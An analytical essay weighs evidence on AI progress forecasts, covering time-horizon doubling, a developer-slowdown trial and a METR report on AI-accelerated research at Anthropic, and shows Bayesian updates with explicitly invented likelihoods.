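In spring 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warned that the study did not show human-level AI arriving in five years and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That conclusion was reasonable given a seven-month doubling time, which put month-long tasks in 2029. Faster growth has since removed much of the support for that conclusion.

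The aggressive forecasts have a mixed record too. According to Naam, AI 2027 predicted that agents would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, who is no sceptic, estimates a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. If "months" means at least two, the scenario was ahead of Todd's estimate by about 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent rate.

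On research speed, though, the AI Futures team now puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, they thought uplift was one of the measures on which reality lagged furthest behind it. Most of that reversal came from one report about one company, so it reflects a change in the evidence more than events in those three months.

The narrower reading of the trial, that people can't tell how much AI speeds them up, has held up much better than the reading that its slowdown is a lasting fact about AI. METR's second experiment weakened the latter by pointing, though only weakly, to a speedup.

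### How much should each finding have changed anyone's mind?

A finding should move a forecast only if it was more likely on one view than on the other. Take someone who gives a 20% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030. The likelihoods below are invented, and each row starts again from 20%:

| Finding | Chance of it if automation comes by 2030 | Chance of it if not | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
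| Horizons doubled every seven months | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| AI slowed experienced developers in early 2025 | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| A horizon of at least 16 hours by March 2026 | 50% | 20% | 38% |

The time-horizon trend should have changed people's forecasts only a little. Many sceptics already accepted that AI was improving rapidly at tests but questioned what the tests meant, so they would have expected something like the steep trend METR found on its test tasks.

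The trial's result surprised almost everyone who had forecast it, so it was unlikely under both short and long timelines and does little to distinguish between them. It should have changed people's trust in reported speedups far more than their dates. Moving a forecast from 2030 to 2050 because of the trial would make sense only if a slowdown with early-2025 tools were very unlikely in a world where AI automates research by 2030, but tools can improve a great deal in five years.

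The 16-hour result is stronger evidence, because the seven-month doubling trend implied only about four hours. A sceptic could still argue that the gap between test performance and real work has widened. We also can't simply multiply the figures in the first and third rows, because both come from the same kind of task and share its flaws.

METR's report on Anthropic surprised forecasters the most. Suppose we start with a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup, roughly what Kokotajlo's settings gave. Suppose also that an investigation like METR's would report such a speedup 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. In a thousand such cases, the investigation would report 24 real speedups and 96 false ones, so a report would raise the chance that the speedup is real to only 20%. If the 10% were 2% instead, the chance would rise to 56%.

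Restricting the model to runs that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as certain. It is far from certain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. The authors' real starting point was probably higher than the model's 4%, because their overall forecasts also draw on other evidence and the 4% doesn't allow for mistakes in the model.

OpenAI provides a partial test of whether AI is the main reason for Anthropic's acceleration. Its researchers also have very capable agents, and many use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day, so OpenAI's models should be improving faster too. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its models were improving only slightly faster, on a measure similar to METR's. This is evidence against AI greatly speeding up research, unless Anthropic's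 models help researchers much more than OpenAI's do.

How much METR's report should have changed someone's view also depends on what they already believed. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Readers who believed that estimate already expected roughly what METR reported. The report was new evidence for those who had dismissed the estimate as a company's account of itself, though much of that evidence also came from Anthropic.
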